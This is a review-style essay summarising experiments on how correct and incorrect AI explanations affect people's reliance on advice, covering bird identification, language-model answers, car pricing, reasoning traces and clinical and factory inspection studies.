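An AI can give correct advice with a wrong explanation, or wrong advice with an explanation that looks sound. Experiments that sort cases only by whether the advice was right do not distinguish these cases from others. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) did so in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, a study of 136 people who identified birds from photographs.

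Participants first named the bird themselves, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their minds. Six of the AI's 12 answers were right and six were wrong, and three of the explanations in each group were wrong. Some people saw explanations in words, such as "a yellow belly black stripes on its breast and a grey head". Others saw the three photographs that the AI's calculations rated most similar.

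Morrison and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, which is not the same as being faithful. By this definition, three pictures of yellow-breasted chats correctly explain the answer "yellow-breasted chat" even when the bird is another species. In another case, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but supported its answer with pictures of three other species.

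The table gives the results for people who saw photographs. It covers only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both. A test of bird knowledge had divided participants into experts and non-experts.

| AI's answer | Photographs | Appropriate response | How often experts did this | How often non-experts did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Fit the answer | Switch to the AI's answer | 56% | 91% |
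| Right | Do not fit | Switch to the AI's answer | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong | Fit the answer | Keep own answer | 29% | 4% |
| Wrong | Do not fit | Keep own answer | 57% | 6% |

When the AI gave wrong advice, experts who had already named the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs explaining the advice didn't fit it, but only 29% of the time if they did. Convincing explanations therefore made wrong advice more harmful. When the advice was right, photographs that didn't fit it made non-experts significantly less likely to accept it. Experts may have reacted similarly, though that difference was less certain (*p* = 0.10).

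Non-experts almost always gave up a correct answer when the AI disagreed, whatever the pictures showed. Most of their first answers were wrong, so this result is based on few cases. Still, it seems mismatched pictures can protect only operators who know enough to see the mismatch and who trust their own answers.

The mismatched pictures may also have helped partly because they often happened to fit the correct answer. In about 60% of the cases where the AI's answer was wrong and the pictures didn't match it, the pictures were consistent with the bird in the photograph. For one Tennessee warbler, the AI answered "orange-crowned warbler" but showed three Tennessee warblers. An expert who had named the bird correctly therefore saw support for that answer as well as a reason to doubt the AI.

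Written explanations showed a weaker pattern. Whether the description fitted the AI's answer made no significant difference to how often experts kept a correct answer. Beginning the explanation with "This is definitely" rather than "This might be" had no detectable effect on how much people relied on the AI. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reported that people's preference for words or pictures also affected their decisions. That paper comes from the same group and has the same task and number of participants, so it should not count as an independent replication.

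None of these comparisons includes people who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the table shows that a convincing explanation of wrong advice is worse than an unconvincing one, but not whether either is worse than no explanation.

A wrong explanation may also do harm after the operator has stopped using the aid. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) found what they call a misinformation effect, in which incorrect explanations damaged people's reasoning and knowledge of how to do a task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the task as naming the architectural style of buildings with the help of written explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered the joint accuracy of people and the AI, and people also did worse when they later did the task alone. This would matter most in jobs where the operator must take over when the aid fails, because the explanations would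 have weakened the skill needed to do so.

Some losses from wrong explanations don't appear in standard measures of reliance. Campagner and colleagues list the eight combinations that arise when a person's first answer, the AI's advice, and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong. In one, the first answer and the advice are both right, but the final decision is wrong. A bad explanation could cause this by making the person doubt their first answer. The reliance measures in the bird study exclude this combination because they cover only cases where either the person or the AI was wrong at first. Cabitza, one of Campagner's co-authors, had earlier examined misleading explanations with other colleagues in *Explanations considered harmful*.

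Real explanations are often partly right, which makes these findings hard to apply. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that experiments with plainly right or wrong explanations do not show how understanding changes as explanations become gradually less correct. Other researchers have compared real explanation methods that differ in correctness, but those methods also differ in appearance and complexity, either of which could account for the results. A designer who knows that a method describes the model correctly nine times in ten can't yet tell how much harm the incorrect explanations will do.

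### Would operators behave the same way?

Online participants have less reason to be careful than an operator whose mistake could injure someone. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, and Alufaisan and colleagues paid everyone $4, so participants earned nothing extra for checking carefully. Flat pay probably exaggerates overreliance, since higher pay for correct answers reduced it in the maze experiments. But low pay for accuracy can't explain all overreliance. Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each review judged correctly and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could do by always following the AI, and explanations still made wrong advice more convincing on the beer reviews.

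Lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the harm. Morrison and colleagues recruited participants through birding and conservation groups as well as a paid panel, and convincing pictures misled even those who did best on their test. Expertise did help, since experts kept correct answers far more often than non-experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with lower prices because the original ones may have been unfamiliar to participants, and the harm remained. Neither study tested people doing their own jobs, where they may have information that the AI lacks and be accountable for the decision.

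The experiments were short, which could distort the results in either direction. The review experiments took about 13 minutes and the bird study about 24. An operator who uses an aid for months might learn which cases it gets wrong, which is the kind of knowledge Cabrera and colleagues supplied in writing, but might also stop reading the explanations. Participants in several of these experiments learned after each case whether they had been right. Many operators don't get this feedback, so an aid's weaknesses may be easier to learn in the online experiments than at work.

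The aids in these experiments also made many more mistakes than most organisations would tolerate. The AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews, roughly 30% of the reoffending cases and half of the birds. Researchers need frequent errors to measure how people respond to them, but these errors may also keep people alert, as the results of Gegoff and colleagues suggest. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand cases, a 20-minute online test is likely to overestimate how vigilant its operators will be.

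## Experiments with written explanations from language models

A classifier's explanation usually comes from a separate method that highlights words or retrieves similar photographs. A language model can write reasons for any answer, in the same fluent prose as the answer itself. For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. It supplied a paragraph of reasons each time. Participants later rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with reasons averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

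These explanations were also unfaithful by design, because the researchers had given the model the answer in advance. This may not reduce readers' trust. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which people trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones when they saw only one at a time.

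### Longer explanations, higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were right. In the second of two experiments, some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others with a short one (24 to 34 words). The rest came only with a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long.

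Longer explanations did not help people tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the wording ("sure" or "not sure") without regard to how confident the model was. But even with the models' ordinary explanations, in the first experiment, people scored only about 0.6, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

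The researchers then simulated a display whose wording matched the model's confidence by keeping only the responses where it already did. This improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it did not help them choose the right answer more often on the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer than the model's. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

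### Reasons, sources and contradictions

In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The questions came from children's books of odd facts, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly. Theta was right half the time. Its answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

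| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, because agreement with right answers rose more. The rate of agreement with wrong answers was high because the true answers were surprising and people often already believed the wrong ones.

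Participants agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when the responses included sources. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, so the benefit did not require everyone to check. However, the links all led to real and relevant pages, and a model that supplied poor or invented sources might mislead people instead.

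Explanations also seemed to satisfy people's curiosity. 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, but only 28% did after a wrong answer with an explanation. An operator who stops asking questions may miss the information that would have exposed the error.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that could alert readers to the error. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is only about half. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. The evidence is limited to three questions, and the researchers did not insert the contradictions at random. It still suggests a drawback to more polished prose, since removing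 a contradiction without correcting the answer would remove a useful warning.

### More accurate but no better at catching errors

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows that written explanations can improve decisions without improving error detection. Its 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars but were not professionals. Each saw photographs and specifications for 16 cars from a German website and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

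The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each price three times: once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. The third assessment, the overall verdict, was the advice. One group of 60 saw only the overall verdict, a second also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, and a third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation. The last group saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The researchers selected cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

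| What people saw | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.3 |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.2 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.4 |

The values of *d′* (sensitivity) are again rough, but they are low in every group and differ little.

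Each group made 960 decisions, and the aid's overall verdict was correct in 720 of them. Compared with people who saw only that verdict, those who saw everything followed about 69 more correct verdicts and rejected about 20 fewer wrong ones, a net gain of 49 correct decisions, or 5.1 percentage points. Mostly, they were more willing to agree with an aid that was more accurate than they were. Accepting every verdict would have given 75% accuracy, higher than any group achieved.

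On these figures, the fullest display would still leave people worse off if following a wrong verdict were more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

The evidence that written explanations improved accuracy is modest. They raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the 95% interval extended to no effect. The clearest sign of harm came from showing the separate verdicts rather than from the written explanations. Showing the verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy, and it reduced the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, a statistically significant drop.

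Showing the two separate verdicts did harm when they agreed. For those cars, it led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but to reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference to either rate.

Agreement between the separate verdicts was no reason to trust the advice more, because the overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars either way. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants may have treated the verdicts as independent, and they received no feedback that might have shown them otherwise.

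Outside the experiment, agreement may well predict correctness, in which case following it would be sensible. The experiment also had only eight wrongly judged cars in each category. Still, designers can't assume that people will know how much weight to give agreement. The written explanations didn't help people interpret disagreement either, because each one supported its own verdict without explaining why the other differed.

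### Prose, highlights and evidence

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared prose with highlighting as ways for the same model to present its reasons. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether tutors' messages to students were effective praise, meaning praise that acknowledges something specific the student did instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each message, and 80% of its labels were correct. Participants judged 20 messages with each of five displays, one of which showed no AI label.

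| Shown with the label | Wrong labels followed: tutors | Wrong labels followed: others | Right labels rejected: tutors | Right labels rejected: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Highlights in the message | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

Written reasoning significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Perhaps this is because the written reasoning was a finished argument, while people had to judge the highlighted words for themselves. Neither form significantly changed accuracy. Participants took about 6 or 7 seconds per message when they saw only the label and 10 to 13 seconds when they also saw either kind of explanation.

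The overreliance figures include many mistakes that people would have made anyway. When participants saw no label, they gave the wrong answer in just over half of the cases where the AI was wrong. Without help, the tutors were also no more accurate than the other participants (69.6% against 71.4%), so the experiment provides little evidence about operators who perform a task better than the aid.

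Another option is to show the operator the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same page. One group saw no further explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

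People used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict and 32.1% with reasons for the certainty. These differences were not statistically significant. But explanations did make people less likely to open all of the documents. Without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 57% and 55% in the two groups with explanations.

Reading less did no detectable harm here, possibly because the explanations summarised the documents and people could open them when something looked wrong. Reading less would be riskier if a summary misreported its source. Caution also took no extra effort in this experiment, because participants who chose "do more research" did not have to do any. An operator who has to investigate every doubtful case might accept more verdicts.

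Placing evidence beside the advice probably encourages people to read it. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues followed links in a far smaller share of cases. The studies differ in other ways, but opening a document on the same page takes less effort than visiting a website, which fits the account of checking that Vasconcelos and colleagues based on their maze experiments.

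### Can people find errors in a model's reasoning?

Some language models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace does not necessarily show how the model actually reached its answer, even though it may look like a record of that process. Users of the best-known commercial models generally see a summary of the trace rather than the trace itself.

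Palod and colleagues tested both forms on 125 high-school graduates, who judged a model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but generally could not solve the problems themselves. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Some groups saw an argument that another model had written afterwards.

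| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. When traces are compared with the answer alone, the study's figures don't support this. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. People who saw a one-sided argument did accept wrong answers more often, but only by about 4 percentage points. With 25 people and about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance,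 and so could the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

Participants were poor judges of which explanations described the model's reasoning. In 83.0% of cases, they said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. They said the same of the actual traces in 56.5% of cases. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. A confusing trace may sometimes be a sign that the model has gone wrong, and if so, rewriting it as a clear argument would hide that sign.

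The layout of the reasoning may also affect whether people can find a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in some of GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them the same solution in six formats. The table shows four of these formats.

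| Format | Planted errors correctly located | Sound solutions wrongly flagged | Chose this format as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain series of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. More people also named the series of smaller problems than the plain steps as the best format for locating errors, although the series produced the most false alarms. These results support testing a format on real mistakes before adopting it. However, they probably overstate how well an operator would do, because participants were asked to look for errors and could compare a flawed version of a problem with a sound one. Each percentage is also based on fewer than 50 judgements.

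Readers who are not looking for errors may pay more attention to the conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested flawed chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Those who trusted it more detected fewer errors. People were also poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled them in themselves.

Experts may rely on superficial features too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung, et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in a tournament where teams gave their own answer, saw answers and explanations from two AI agents, and then decided on a final answer. Of the 57 features of the explanations examined, the coherence of the reasoning and its grasp of the question, as rated by a language model, were among the best predictors of whether an answer was right. The presence of quotations and how closely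 the explanation's wording matched the question were better predictors of the players' choices. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only leading predictor of both correctness and the players' choices. The study was observational, so it cannot show that quotations caused the players to trust an answer.

However, these players abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, though the rate rose above 10% when both agents gave the same wrong answer. Agreement swayed them, as it had the car buyers, but they had better reason to trust it, because different people had built the agents using a variety of models.

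## Studies of clinicians and inspectors

Most participants in the online experiments were not experts, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Clinicians and quality inspectors know their subject and make similar decisions every day, so they should be better at noticing when an explanation makes no sense. Researchers have tested this by giving them cases from their own field, along with advice that is sometimes wrong.

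### A biased model that revealed its faults

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) made the faults in their explanations as obvious as they could. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians had no help with the first two patients and saw a model's ratings for the next six.

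Some of these ratings came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a type of saliency map (an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced a model's output). The ordinary model's heatmap for one pneumonia patient highlighted the relevant part of the lung. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

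| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73% |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | about 64% |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to see that the biased model was making errors and stop relying on it. But the heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy by only about two points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. The loss came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

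The biased advice worsened clinicians' decisions, and the explanations failed to prevent this. Clinicians with heatmaps did slightly better than those without, whichever model they used, so the experiment provides no evidence that a bad explanation is worse than none. It does cast doubt on using explanations as a safeguard, which US regulators had encouraged by asking developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning.

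To notice even such an obvious fault, Jabbour argues, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what it concluded from it. Müller (2024) also points out this limitation in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. A clinician who sees highlighted bones might conclude that the model is judging age, but might equally assume that the overlay is imprecise. The participants were not radiologists, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

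### Four reasons for an antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with a simulated recommendation, which was the best drug in eight cases and a poor one in four. One of the poor recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with high blood pressure and heart disease, a choice that published guidelines advise against.

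The recommendation came with one of three explanations or none. The empty explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The rule-based explanation gave prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

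| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice | Average over all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Empty | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.298 with wrong advice alone, and 0.262 with the same wrong advice and a feature-based explanation. Only the drop from 0.357 to 0.262 was significant in this analysis. This does not prove that the explanation did harm, because the difference between the two scores with wrong advice is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

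The pattern is still plausible. Listing four items from a patient's history makes a recommendation look tailored to that patient but does not explain why those items favour the drug. A prescribing rule gives the clinician something to compare with the recommendation. Neither clinicians' confidence nor their ratings of the recommendations' helpfulness varied significantly with the type of explanation, so their opinions would not have revealed a difference.

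Jacobs and colleagues also found that knowing about AI did not make clinicians better at using it. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, against 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Greater familiarity went with higher confidence but slightly lower accuracy. In the restaurant game, the players who felt best informed also made somewhat worse choices.

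### Arrows, boxes and comparison images

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each received a written diagnosis for eight patients. For half of the patients, an arrow on the X-ray also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and 3.4 points among the radiologists. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant.

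All of the advice was right, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so a physician who accepted everything without looking would have had a perfect score. The result shows that arrows reduced underreliance among people with less training, but not whether the same arrows would have made wrong advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues report that physicians in their earlier experiment, which used the same patients, often failed to reject wrong advice.

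Researchers have since tested two types of explanation on 132 radiologists and 88 internal medicine and emergency physicians. Some participants saw a box around the suspicious part of the X-ray. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray. Each physician read eight X-rays, with correct advice for six and wrong advice for two.

When the advice was right, physicians whose advice came with a box made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those given comparison images. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with a comparison image. They also agreed faster with advice that had a box, whether it was right or wrong.

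A box directs the eye to one place, so it is quick to use, but it doesn't remind the physician what else the image might show. Physicians did not rate the two types significantly differently for usefulness, so they seem not to have noticed the effect on their own behaviour. The experiment had no advice-only condition, so it can't show whether either type did harm. Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment might also have missed a modest difference between the two types.

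### Heatmaps in a factory

The best evidence that explanations help professionals comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first of two experiments, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected images of 200 electronic products, 28 of which had a missing, wrong or faulty component. The workers averaged nearly 14 years of experience and knew the products well. They had up to 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds per image, similar to their normal pace.

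Every worker saw an image of a faultless product for reference and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half also saw a heatmap marking the suspected defect. In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They also saw an AI score, with or without a heatmap, but had no reference image.

| | Factory: score | Factory: score and heatmap | Radiology: score | Radiology: score and heatmap |
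|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Approximate *d′* | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for faulty and sound items. Senoner and colleagues use it because most items were sound, so a worker who approved everything would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The values of *d′* (sensitivity) are again rough.

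With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more correct advice, rejected more wrong advice and worked just as fast, at about five seconds per image. Their median error rate fell by four fifths, and their average error rate fell by less, from 11.4% to 3.7%. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

Senoner and colleagues compared the heatmaps with advice alone in a task that replicated the participants' own job, and found a large benefit. This is evidence against any general claim that explanations mislead operators. But the study provides less evidence about wrong advice than readers might infer from the percentages, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 images, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. A different five mistakes might have been harder to spot.

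### What made checking possible?

A worker with the heatmap and the reference image could look at the marked spot on both products and see whether a component was missing. The score alone didn't show which component to look at. This fits the view that explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task. The reference image alone can't explain the gain, because both groups had it, but it may be why the heatmap was so useful. Senoner and colleagues did not test a heatmap without the reference image.

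Their results also suggest that expertise was not the main reason for the benefit. When they repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. People can notice differences between pictures of circuit boards without any experience of working with them.

Chest X-rays are harder to check in this way. A heatmap can direct a radiologist to a shadow, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion, and has no picture of the patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. The heatmaps helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept that an X-ray was clear. Going by the figures, false alarms on the 43 clear X-rays fell from about 14 per radiologist to 10.

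Radiologists with heatmaps also rejected wrong advice less often, as did many people in the online experiments. The AI was again wrong in five cases, so the drop of seven percentage points amounts to about one more wrong suggestion accepted for every three radiologists. On average they found as many lesions as before and raised fewer false alarms, which is an improvement even if missing a lesion is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But the estimate for lesions found has a margin of error of more than four percentage points, so it does not rule out a small increase in missed lesions.

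### Recent trials with language models and insulin doses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group had no help. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or its step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis.

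Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 12.2 percentage points above no help and 7.2 above the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the list did only 2.5 points better than those without help, about half the gain from the diagnosis alone, and neither gain was statistically significant. The list's small benefit may be surprising, because physicians are trained to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon.

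When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who also saw a list of rejected alternatives gave that wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Those who saw the diagnosis alone gave it 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw the reasoning gave it 30% of the time. The list may make it look as though GPT-4 compared its first choice with the alternatives and found it better.

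These comparisons are all less certain, however, because GPT-4's advice changed with the format it was asked to use. Its diagnosis was right for 75% of patients when it gave one answer, 80% when it reasoned step by step and 65% when it produced a list. The groups therefore saw wrong advice about different patients, and some mistakes may have been more convincing than others.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It had no significant advantage when they looked only at patients for whom all the formats were right or all were wrong, though this left fewer cases. The trial is good evidence that a hospital should compare complete outputs before choosing one, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped radiologists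 catch mistakes.

Other recent results show little or no benefit from adding an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a saliency map. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Neurosurgeons already know where to look on a brain scan, so they may learn little from a map of the same area.

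He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 patients. The average gap between their doses and those of an expert panel was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the AI's suggested dose, and 0.89 with the suggestion and an explanation listing what had influenced it. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 out of 10. They saw the same patients at each stage, at least a week apart, so some of the change may be due to practice.

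He and colleagues then tested faulty explanations with 10 patients. Without telling the clinicians, they shuffled the factors and their supposed effects so that the explanation contradicted medical knowledge. The benefit of the explanations shrank, and in some cases reversed. Junior doctors, with one to three years of experience, were the most susceptible.

This is one of the few tests of deliberately wrong explanations on professionals, and it suggests that experience offers some protection. However, it included only four junior and four senior clinicians. Its measure of benefit also combined accuracy with confidence. A doctor who found the explanation baffling and became less sure of a good dose would count as having benefited less, even though the patient received the same treatment and losing confidence was arguably the right response.

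### Explanations in daily work

Professionals in an experiment know that someone wants them to look at the advice, but at work they can ignore it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to assess bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without a reason, which left the radiologist less certain than before.

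Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements, and they put effort into questioning each result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the results did not become part of their decisions. The tools gave no reasons for their results, so the study did not directly test bad explanations. But it does show that operators may set unexplained advice aside, so an experiment that forces people to consider the advice could exaggerate its influence.

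When an aid does explain its recommendations, clinicians may use only part of them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while treating simulated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with an aid that explained its recommendations. The explanations generally raised their confidence in the aid, but some clinicians ignored it and some relied on it. Others negotiated, adopting the parts of a recommendation they agreed with and changing the rest.

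Clinicians who negotiate with advice neither fully follow it nor fully reject it. For example, a clinician can give the recommended drug at half the recommended dose, which might be a sensible correction or a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one. Clinicians can also use an explanation selectively to justify a treatment they have already chosen, citing the part that supports it and ignoring the rest. The explanation would then raise their confidence without changing their decision, which could also account for the confidence ratings in the insulin experiment. Researchers can't determine whether this happens by asking clinicians to think aloud, because people may sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice.

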